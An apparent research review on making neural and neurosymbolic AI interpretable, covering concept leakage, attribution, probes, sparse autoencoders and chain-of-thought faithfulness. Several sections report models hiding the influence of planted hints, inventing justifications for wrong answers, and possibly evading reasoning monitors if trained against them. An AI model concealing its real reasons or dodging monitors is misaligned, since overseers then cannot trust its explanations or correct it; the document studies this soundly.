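Concept labels are the direct way to make symbols match their names, because training can then penalise the network for reporting a pedestrian as a red light. In the worst case, though, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misidentify concepts in the others. Large pretrained models could supply the labels more cheaply than people, but they make mistakes even on basic concepts.

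A single labelled picture of each concept can greatly help a network learn the intended concepts if they look different from one another. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) trained networks on pairs of digits that were both even or both odd, with the sum as the label, and tested them on mixed pairs. An earlier method without labelled pictures recognised 27% of the digits and got 5% of the sums right. With one labelled picture per digit, and slightly altered copies of it, their method recognised 96% of the digits and got 93% of the sums right.

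A similar gap appeared on 4-by-4 Sudoku boards, which the model had to classify as valid or invalid. The earlier method classified 76% of the boards correctly but recognised only 32% of the digits, compared with 25% for random guessing. The new method got 90% of the boards and 99% of the digits right. Another existing method, which combines labelled pictures with the semantic loss, did equally well on Sudoku, so most of the improvement there came from the labelled pictures. The same idea fell short on driving, perhaps because a pedestrian in a street scene is much harder to isolate than a digit on a blank background.

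Training on several tasks helps by making the rules stricter, and the choice of task matters. If the model in the toy problem must also predict whether the first digit is larger than the second, the 60 readings fall to 15. If it must predict the product instead, they fall to four. Neither the sum nor the product depends on the order of the digits, so a network trained on both can still swap 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, although Marconato and colleagues write that the two together leave only the correct reading. Training on all three tasks leaves just one reading.

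Builders can get a similar effect by adding a rule to an existing task. For example, the rule that a light cannot be red and green at once catches a network that reports pedestrians as red lights, but only if the data include people crossing in front of a car with a green light. The rule does not catch a network that reports every red light as a pedestrian.

Where shortcuts remain, an ensemble can at least reveal them. A method called bears trains several extractors and rewards them for interpreting the same inputs differently. One might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse, but both will label green lights the same way. Their averaged output is then confident about green lights and uncertain about the other two. Ordinary neurosymbolic predictors don't reveal the problem this way, because they tend to be very confident even about badly grounded concepts.

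The independence assumption from the driving example is part of the reason. To express uncertainty about whether two digits are "1, 0" or "0, 1", a model should give each option a probability of 0.5. If it treats the digits as independent, it instead has to give all four combinations a probability of 0.25, including "1, 1" and "0, 0", which lead to a different answer. Training therefore pushes the model towards a single reading instead of expressing uncertainty. A newer method avoids this by using a single, more expressive extractor instead of an ensemble, and Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or improves on bears.

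An ensemble can also reduce the labelling needed, because people can focus on the uncertain concepts, where labels are most useful. Agreement between extractors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because several extractors can produce the same wrong interpretation.

### Right concepts that carry too much

Concept labels are standard in concept bottleneck models, which Koh and others introduced in 2020. Such a model first predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as a bird's wing colour and size, and then uses them to predict the output, such as the species. The second step is usually a learned function rather than a set of given rules. A user can read the concepts as an explanation and correct one to see how the prediction changes.

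Labels for every concept make a model much less likely to mistake a pedestrian for a red light. But a concept's value is a number, which can carry more information than a yes or no. An extractor could report "black wings" as 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another, and both would round to yes and count as correct. The second step could learn to tell the species apart by that difference, and a user who read "black wings" would not know it was doing so.

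Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this follows from the way people train these models. Training requires each component of the model's internal representation to predict its concept. It does not require the component to contain nothing else, and in the extreme case a component could encode the entire picture and still meet the requirement. A true bottleneck would need a further condition:

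I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0

Here X is the input, C_j is the true value of concept j, and Z_j is the component that represents it. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The equation means that once the concept's true value is known, the component reveals nothing more about the input. To encourage this, Almudévar and colleagues add a small network that predicts the component from the concept's label and penalise the difference between the prediction and the actual component, so anything in the component that the label cannot account for raises the penalty.

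To measure leakage, they left some known attributes out of the concept list and tested how much the model's representation revealed about those attributes beyond what the listed concepts did. The figures below give this leakage as a share of the total uncertainty about the missing attributes, alongside accuracy on the main task.

| Data set | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
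|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (coloured shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The clearest example is in the first two rows, where both models predicted the listed concepts with 100% accuracy, so checking the concepts would not have revealed a problem. But when the penalty removed the extra information, task accuracy on MPI3D fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Nearly all of the ordinary model's success had depended on information outside the listed concepts.

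Results on photographs were more mixed. Leakage was already small for the birds and animals, and on CIFAR-10 even the strongest penalty hardly reduced it. Some variants increased leakage. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, leaked 43.2% on MPI3D, compared with 35.0% for a standard network with no concepts.

Leakage can also spoil corrections. To set a concept to "yes" in an ordinary bottleneck model, the usual procedure overwrites its component with a high value, the 95th percentile of its values across the data. This also deletes any other information the component carried. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase an ordinary model's error. Models with a mild or medium penalty responded best to corrections when some concepts were still uncorrected. On the animal photographs, where there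 was little leakage, corrections worked about equally well for all the models.

Rules fixed in advance leave less room for this than a learned second step, because they cannot learn to decode the decimals, but they leave some. If the right action is "stop" because of a fallen tree, and trees are not on the concept list, training can reduce the error only by raising the probability of a pedestrian or a red light. An incomplete list of concepts can therefore produce a false explanation in a neurosymbolic predictor too.

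### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) also starts from the fact that concept lists are incomplete, but draws the opposite conclusion, that a model needs some leakage to be worth using. A model cannot reliably identify reptiles if its concepts don't include "scales". Real lists nearly always have such gaps, because labels are expensive and people can't foresee every concept a future task will need. On the bird photographs, bottleneck models that limited leakage lost more accuracy than others when the list was short.

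The paper also disputes that leakage makes a model uninterpretable. There is no agreed measure of interpretability, so Espinosa Zarlenga uses criteria that researchers can measure. Leakage is "benign" if the outputs and concepts remain accurate and corrections still improve the output. To achieve this, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to perform well both when it predicts the concepts itself and when all of them are set to their true values. The extra information can then help without making the model ignore corrections. This answers part of Almudévar and colleagues' complaint, since the harm they found to corrections may come from how people train leaky models rather than from leakage itself.

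It does less for explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a user cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts, leaky or not. The reply seems to confuse explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining the model's prediction. An incomplete list cannot do the first, but in a model without leakage it does the second, because the model's second step has no other input. When such a model lacks a concept it needs, it gets the answer wrong, and an ordinary accuracy test will show the error. A leaky model can get the answer right and still give an explanation that omits the deciding factor.

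The better choice depends on the job. A birdwatcher would probably take the more accurate model. A safety engineer has more reason to worry about leakage, which Espinosa Zarlenga accepts can severely weaken corrections when conditions differ from those in training. A human supervisor is most likely to need corrections in unfamiliar conditions.

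## Can an explanation module added to a trained model show how it decided?

A concept bottleneck model is trained to use named concepts. The language models behind today's agents have no such built-in concepts, so explaining one requires a tool added after training. The tool may score how much each part of the input influenced the output, read concepts from the model's internal values, or pass on the model's own written reasoning. Any of these can produce an explanation that sounds right but is wrong, so it helps to start with how to detect such errors.

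### Change the cause and run it again

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe an explanation that passes the test. Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. When called with 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9, and the range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The names "max" and "min" may have caused the error, because they suggest the limits of a range. If so, neutral names should prevent it. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

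The repetition matters because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as proof that an explanation is faithful.

A model's explanation can fail to predict its own answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Many people would accept that explanation, but the principle has nothing to do with gender, so swapping the men and the women should not change the answer. After the swap, the model chose to swerve into the men. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per question, so chance may have played a part,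 though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns the test into a definition with two requirements. The explanation must predict the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered changes of that kind. Otherwise, the model might go wrong on a sentence full of blanks because the sentence is strange, regardless of which words are missing.

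### Scores for each part of the input

Feature attribution scores each word or pixel by its influence on the output. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. Perturbation methods remove parts and run the model again. Both fall short of the definition above, because the effect of a tiny change poorly predicts the effect of a large one, and an input with parts removed may be unlike anything in the training data.

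SHAP, one of the best-known methods, adds the parts of the input in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output. Suppose the car's camera shows both a pedestrian and a red light, and the output is 1 for "stop" and 0 for "go". Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5. A second car that brakes at half force for either one and at full force for both gets the same scores. But removing the red light halves the braking in the second car and changes nothing in the first, so the scores alone don't show what removing the light would do.

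Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this sort for any method that is complete (the scores add up to the total change in output) and linear (the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores). For model classes as rich as neural networks, such a method, including SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing about how the model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the parameter names.

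Attribution methods do not always fail. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with what happened when researchers changed those features. The scores weakly indicated how much each feature mattered, with a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28, but did not reliably indicate which way it pushed the answer. Attribution for language models is improving, partly by following a prompt word's influence through the words the model generates between the prompt and the answer. One such method, from *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), beat a simpler one in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average.

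### Reading concepts from internal values

A probe looks inside the model instead. For "this flight has departed", this small classifier takes the internal values h from one layer and calculates:

p(departed) = σ(w · h + b)

Training on labelled conversations sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new conversations, the information is present in h.

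A probe can also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, in which researchers assign random labels to words and see whether the probe learns those equally well. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the model contains the information, which the model may not use. To test whether it does, Elazar and others removed the direction in the internal values that a probe relied on and measured how much the model's performance changed.

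Probes find only what people think to look for. A feature dictionary, usually a network called a sparse autoencoder, searches without labels. It approximates the internal values x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j

Each d_j is a direction, and z_j is its activation strength. Training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty on the strengths, so that only a few features are active at once. A person or another AI model then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

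A close approximation can still use the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from 3,200 known features packed into 100 numbers. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four dictionary designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly common ones, whereas a safety engineer may well be looking for a rare one.

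On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with versions whose directions or activation patterns were kept at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 for making targeted edits, against 0.72. Good scores on these tests are therefore not enough to show that a dictionary's features are real. The ordinary features may still be meaningful, because the versions kept near random values could still learn. Under the limit used, a direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 is a perfect match.

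### Finding the information without fixing the error

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether such tools could correct a model's mistakes. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, read 400 patient cases and identified 65 of the 144 that doctors had judged hazardous, or 45%. A probe of its internal values scored 98.2% at distinguishing hazardous from harmless cases.

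Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions, but that probably overstates the gap. The 98.2% is the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, while the 45% is the share of hazards caught, so the difference between them means little. The 45% also came from a keyword search that missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and a better search raised it to 73%. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real patient messages. Two thirds of the doctor's cases were hazardous, compared with only 6% of the real messages, so a probe that only recognised which half a case came from would score about 83%.

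The attempts at correction are more informative. Basu and colleagues altered the internal values of Qwen and of Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck language model, while the models answered.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 hazard features from a dictionary set to typical levels | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
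| Qwen: push towards "detected" at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push towards "detected" at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Switching off the hazard concepts made Steerling miss more hazards overall, 93 instead of 85. But this effect was not significantly different from that of switching off random concepts, so there is little evidence that the named concepts decided the answers. The pushes in Qwen used the average difference between its internal values on hazards it caught and those it missed. They helped at high strength but left at least three quarters of the misses uncorrected, and at strength 1 they lost as many correct answers as they gained.

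The dictionary result is weaker evidence about dictionaries in general, because Basu and colleagues trained theirs on about 63,000 words and word fragments, compared with 500 million for Korznikov and colleagues. The Basu study also covered only two small models and one task.

Karvonen and colleagues used a less demanding test, whether a tool helps someone predict what a model would do. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs Claude could also query a feature dictionary or one of two other tools that describe internal values in words. None of the three improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits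 that changed the behaviour.

The same kinds of tool have helped auditors when researchers had deliberately trained a hidden quirk into a model, because a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt stands out. They may also be more useful on questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model silently recognised a test, but nobody can check the answers to those questions.

### The model's own account

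Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike the other explainers, this text can be part of what causes the answer, because the model takes its earlier words as input when it produces later ones. But the text leaves out whatever the network computes between words.

In tests published in 2025, Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and selected the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, training rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers over 99% of the time, but in most scenarios they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, and they often invented a justification for the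 wrong answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour without artificial, planted hints. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no 198 times out of 200, reasoning correctly about hemispheres. When they reversed the question, making the correct answer yes, it still answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of those responses, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare them to see the inconsistency.

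Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, and the share that met their criteria ranged from 0.04% to 13%. These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's because the criteria were strict. They also acknowledge that changing the wording may change which facts a model recalls, in which case its answers would be inconsistent but its explanation would not quite be a cover story.

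How often a model appears to disclose a hint's influence depends heavily on whether researchers check its reasoning or only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it did so in neither. Results also depend on the classifier used to judge faithfulness. Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same kind of data and got faithfulness rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%, so a ten-point difference between two studies may come from the classifiers rather than the models.

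### When a partial explanation is still useful

An explanation can leave out a cause and still help a reader. Mayne and colleagues measured this by having other models predict how a model would answer a similar question, with and without its explanation of the first answer:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third of the possible improvement. For the 18 models Mayne and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. They also found that a model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, and took this as a sign of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two models to predict the effects of prompt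 edits on themselves and on each other.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily false, either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that giving models more computing power made them mention hints more often, as much as 90% of the time in some settings. It also reports that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter test, which alters the reasoning so that it should lead to a particular new answer, then checks whether the model gives that answer.

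The best argument for written reasoning is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without it. Dhoot tested this on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some hints stated an answer, while others required a calculation, such as converting two letters to numbers, adding them and taking the remainder after division by 4. When the hint stated an answer, models followed it without saying so more often than they chose that answer by chance. The excess was 3 percentage points at the low end and 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint required a calculation, the excess was at most 5 points, partly because models seldom followed those hints. When they did, they generally wrote out the calculation.

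Written reasoning can also give readers grounds to distrust a model's answer, even when it is an incomplete account of how the network decided. In one response that Dhoot quotes, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the answer should be A, then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." Arcuschin and colleagues likewise consider written reasoning better for flagging bad outputs than for certifying good ones. Basu and colleagues suggest using probes in a similar way, as independent monitors that send doubtful cases to a person. Developers would have to keep the probes running after deployment, but Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, notes that they usually discard such tools at deployment.

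Written reasoning gives more protection with some models than with others. Most of the models in Dhoot's tests needed to write out their steps to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Models usually showed their work even when they didn't need to. Dhoot warns that they could stop doing so if developers trained them against the monitors that read their reasoning.

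## Would a hybrid large enough for general intelligence still be readable?

Probes, feature dictionaries and written reasoning are used to explain an already trained network. Developers can instead decide before training that certain steps of the computation must be readable. This is feasible for a model that adds two digits or brakes for pedestrians. Nobody has yet built such a neurosymbolic system with the breadth of a leading language model, so the dispute about whether it would stay readable rests on arguments and smaller cases.

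### Several readable points in one computation

Yang makes the most specific proposal, which is that a model should expose "checkpoints" as it computes. A checkpoint is an intermediate value that stands for something a person can name, and changing it must change the later steps. It must also have that meaning from the start, so a value doesn't count if researchers need a probe or a feature dictionary to work out what it stands for.

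Yang illustrates this with a neurosymbolic model that handles a customer's refund request. The amount of the refund is a checkpoint, and the company audits the model and can intervene there because the stakes are high. Some invented figures show why one checkpoint may not be enough. Suppose a customer paid $180 for two identical lamps, returns one of them and owes a $10 fee:

refund = price × share returned − fee = 180 × 0.5 − 10 = 80

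If the model arrives at $170, an auditor who sees only the amount can tell that it is too high and replace it. An auditor who also sees the other three values will notice that the model used 1 as the share of lamps returned, so it must have misread how many came back.

Yang compares this design with others by where the readable parts are and when people can read them.

| Where the readable parts are | When people can read them | Example |
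|---|---|---|
| Throughout the model | Before it runs | Decision tree |
| At several points inside | While it runs | Neurosymbolic model with checkpoints |
| At one point inside | While it runs | Concept bottleneck model |
| Only at the input and output | While it runs | Language model with written reasoning |
| Outside the model | After it runs | Probe, feature dictionary |

Yang argues that the second row is the minimum needed to audit and correct a language model. External tools explain an output only after the model has produced it, which is too late to stop it. Written reasoning is also output, so an auditor can reject a bad step but can't trace it to the part of the computation that caused it. A single checkpoint shows only one of the computation's many stages.

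Part of Yang's argument is overstated. An engineer can run a probe while the network is still computing, and an agent's written reasoning usually comes before the harmful tool call. Rejecting that call is enough to stop the refund. The stronger part of the argument is that these tools lack a dependable way to correct the computation.

The evidence against single checkpoints is also thin. Yang cites the tests by Basu and colleagues, in which a model's named hazard concepts had no clear influence on its answers. Further layers of such concepts might have just as little influence. Yang also relies on a proof by Poggio that any efficiently computable function breaks down into a network of simpler ones, but the proof doesn't guarantee that people have words for the intermediate results.

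Yang considers full readability, the first row, impractical because of superposition, in which a network represents more features in a list of numbers than the list has entries. A list of d numbers allows only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. For the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues made, a network that gave each feature its own number would have to be 32 times as wide. Yang would therefore leave most of the network unreadable and require names only at the checkpoints.

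But a few hundred named checkpoint values can't hold everything that a layer of a large network holds, so builders face the same choice as with leakage, between a less capable model and a less complete explanation. Yang's definition requires later steps to depend on the checkpoints but allows them to depend on other things too. In the refund example, the payment could come straight from the checkpoint while the neural part writes the customer a message promising a different sum.

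### More guidance in than explanation out

It is easier to give the best-known hybrids knowledge than to get explanations from them. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems on four scales: how explicitly they reason, what assurances they give, how they interface with people, and how they learn. The interfacing scale covers both directions, because people need to give a system their knowledge and also need explanations from it.

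AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, uses a neural network to guide its search for a proof and Lean, a formal language with a proof checker, to verify the result. A mathematician can give AlphaProof a lemma (a smaller result used in the proof) and can inspect the finished proof. But AlphaProof can't explain why it proposed one lemma and not another, because it makes that choice inside the network. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, likewise follows the rules of the game but can't explain why a move is promising. Chiatti and colleagues find the same asymmetry across DeepMind's Alpha systems.

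This matters little in mathematics, because a valid proof establishes its theorem however the system found it. A refund decision can't be checked independently this way unless the company has already written down everything that makes a refund right.

Language models that use tools extend the same arrangement to a much wider range of tasks. If a model writes and runs a short program, people can read the program and rerun it. But the network still chooses the tool and interprets the result, and Chiatti and colleagues say both steps are often brittle. An early mistake can also carry through the rest of a long task. These systems get their breadth from the opaque part, which decides when to use the readable ones. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment is qualitative, so their scales can't measure how much readability a given design gains.

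Belle and Marcus (2026) argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that scaling up neural networks is not enough, because large models still have problems with reliable symbolic reasoning. They conclude that neurosymbolic methods are the most promising route to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, particularly where people need explanations and trustworthiness. But a system such as AlphaProof can be reliable without being explainable. Belle and Marcus also call the field a "broad church", which is a reason to judge explainability one design at a time.

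### The missing vocabulary

Yang concedes three obstacles to building such models at the scale of a language model. The most basic is that each checkpoint must correspond to a named concept, and a general-purpose system would need concepts for every subject it might encounter. Experts can write the symbols and rules for a closed field such as theorem proving, but Yang considers this intractable for everything a language model covers and cites the Cyc project as evidence.

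Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge as logical statements that a program could reason with. Such a program needs a statement even for something as obvious as a cup holding coffee, and then more statements for cups that are cracked, upside down or already full. Yang describes the project as paused in recent years. Its history is good evidence that people can't write a general vocabulary by hand, but it doesn't show what people and learning programs could build together.

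Yang's alternative is of that mixed kind. Many fields already have symbolic systems, and data-driven methods could align, merge and extend them. This would supply far more named concepts than a team of experts could write, but part of the vocabulary would again be learned. For example, "settlement" may mean a payment in a legal database, a village in a geographical one and the sinking of a foundation in an engineering one. A program that merges the three has to learn to tell these meanings apart. If it confuses them, the name will still look readable, as in a reasoning shortcut.

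Joining the two parts is another obstacle. Yang's representative example is NLProlog, which builds a proof from named relations while a network scores how similar pieces of text are. One step might treat "was born in" as equivalent to "is a native of" with a score of 0.8, and a reader could inspect the step but not the reason for the score. Most such systems also follow a fixed workflow designed for a single task. Yang suggests sharing a template across a category of tasks, but admits that these templates are usually oversimplified.

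The remaining obstacle is deciding which knowledge to put in symbols. Some knowledge follows exact rules, such as whether a file's hash, a short code used to detect changes to the file, is correct. Other knowledge depends on similarity, such as whether two words are near-synonyms, and no finite rule captures it. Ordinary requests mix the two. A refund policy might require customers to return an item within 30 days with no more than reasonable wear. The number of days works well as a checkpoint. "Reasonable wear" would also have a clear name, but the judgment behind it would remain in the network.

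### Five named variables or a billion nameless ones

Suppose that learning did supply the missing vocabulary. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that the result would be no more readable than a neural network, and that people think otherwise because the usual examples are small and come with labels. The standard example comes from the work of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal diagrams. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. As a formula:

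p(s, k, r, w, l) = p(s) × p(k | s) × p(r | s) × p(w | k, r) × p(l | w)

Here s is the season, k the sprinkler, r the rain, w the wet sidewalk and l its slipperiness. Each factor is the probability of one variable given those that directly affect it. With four seasons and yes-or-no values for the other variables, 17 numbers specify the whole model.

The labelled diagram is very easy to read, but the calculation doesn't use the labels. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe sleep. The season affects room temperature and exercise, both of which affect sleep quality and, through it, the next day's productivity. If random strings replaced the labels, the program would behave the same, but a reader could no longer tell what it was about. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internal quantities to things in the world. That task is the same for a node in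 a diagram as for a neuron in a network, and labelling a node "tree" doesn't accomplish it. Wentworth even sees some advantage in unlabelled networks, because people are less likely to assume they know what each part means.

Reasoning shortcuts support this argument, since a network can learn to label pedestrians "red light". But the argument is weaker when a label records where a value came from. The season can come from a calendar, and the sprinkler's state from a sensor on its valve. Engineers can then check the label by checking the sensor, just as the airline's gate relies on flight records for "departed".

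Some learned models keep this advantage. Chiatti and colleagues describe AnyBURL, a program that learns rules from a database of facts about named things, such as patterns of drugs, genes and symptoms that suggest new uses for a drug. The rules are new, but they use names already in the database, so people should be able to read them. Readability is harder to keep when a model has to form its own concepts from pixels or raw text, and a general system would have to form many of them. Chiatti and colleagues likewise see an important challenge in connecting causal reasoning, which typically uses interpretable variables, with data such as images.

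Steven Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but commented that the essay's title was too strong. He compared a neural network that needs N unlabelled parameters for a task with a probabilistic program that needs only M. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the program may still be easier in some literal sense, but nobody can understand either. Byrnes suggested the title "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too" instead.

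Even the assumption that M is much smaller than N may be false. According to another comment on the essay, flexible probabilistic programs generally need about as many parameters as neural networks. They need far fewer only when people understand the process being modeled well, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are too noisy to support more than a simple model, and neither condition holds for a model of the whole world.

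The number of variables matters because somebody has to check what each one stands for. If checking one learned variable takes ten minutes, a person could check a model with five variables in less than an hour, but a model with a billion would take about 83,000 working years. Much of that work might need repeating after the next round of training.

Large diagrams can be hard to read even when every variable has a good name. *Bayesian Networks Are Not the Solution to…* (Cycorp, 2021) uses the same sprinkler example to make this point about diagrams of probabilities. The links in such a diagram usually have a single meaning, such as "causes" or "correlates with". This works well for sprinklers and wet streets, but the link between having a male sibling and having a brother is a definition, and a diagram that mixes different kinds of link becomes hard to understand and trust. Cycorp has a commercial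 interest in the comparison because it makes Cyc, a rival approach, but the example still holds.

Other readers of Wentworth's essay pointed out that a probabilistic model comes with a known method of drawing conclusions. If researchers discovered that a neural network was performing a textbook method of probabilistic inference on an enormous diagram, they would consider it a major advance, even if they couldn't yet say what any node represented. People who build the diagram themselves know the inference method from the start.

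The method also supports some conclusions that don't depend on labels. In the sprinkler model:

p(l | w, s) = p(l | w)

For someone who already knows whether the sidewalk is wet, the season gives no further information about whether it is slippery. An engineer could read this off the diagram even if every label were a random string. In a larger model, the same reasoning could show that certain variables had no bearing on a decision once the values of others were known, so an inspector could ignore them. A densely connected model would let the inspector ignore fewer variables, but this would still be an advantage over an ordinary network.

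Explicit rules alone guarantee much less. A programmer could rewrite a neural network as a long list of rules that each add or multiply two numbers. Each step would be easy to follow, but reading the list would not help anyone understand the network better.

### Readable parts, unreadable wholes

Wentworth makes a related argument about transistors. Engineers know how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to program the processor and how to train a neural network on it, yet the trained network is opaque. A system can therefore be opaque even when people understand its parts and how they are joined.

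The same problem affects any plan to divide a model among many inspectors. Ten thousand people could identify the billion variables of the earlier example in a little over eight years. Each would then understand a small piece, and they would still need to work out what the pieces do together. An inspector who watched a single logic gate in a computer could confirm that the gate was working normally while the computer ran a program that stole money.

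Chiatti and colleagues report a milder version of this in industry. Companies often build AI products from modules that they design and optimise separately, then connect with ordinary code. This speeds up development and allows strict controls on individual neural modules, but errors can spread from one module to the next, and nobody has a formal guarantee about how the whole system behaves.

Still, people do sometimes build readable systems out of readable parts. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code, more than anyone can keep in mind. Yet programmers can find the part that handles a particular device and change it without reading the rest. Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image, is also too complex for most users to understand fully, but its developers can find and change the code for a particular effect.

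The transistor example therefore shows that readable parts don't guarantee a readable system, but it doesn't rule out preserving readability through careful design as a system grows. Software developers have done this to a considerable extent, although large programs contain bugs and security flaws that their own developers have missed for years.

It is less clear that learned systems can follow this example. Programmers divide their work into parts, each with a limited job and a documented way to use it, so that colleagues can follow it. Training rewards good outputs, and unless developers impose such a division, it doesn't favour one that people would find natural. Even if a readable system is possible, developers might choose an equally capable opaque one because it would be easier to build.

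### What changes with size

Some advantages of a hybrid don't depend on its size. If the payment system pays whatever amount is at the refund checkpoint, that amount causes the payment, whether the model has ten variables or ten billion. A probe's estimate of the amount doesn't cause anything unless someone connects it to the payment system. Yang is right to make this difference in kind central. Another such advantage is a known method of inference, which lets inspectors understand how the model combines its variables before they know what any of them mean.

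Both advantages concern a value's role in the calculation. Hybrids differ from neural networks only in degree when it comes to what the values mean. A hybrid may have fewer variables to interpret, and more of them may come from sensors, records or vocabularies that people wrote. That advantage can be large in a narrow system but shrinks as more of the vocabulary comes from training. Wentworth's title is therefore too strong for the systems people build today, but the warning about learned variables holds for a general system.

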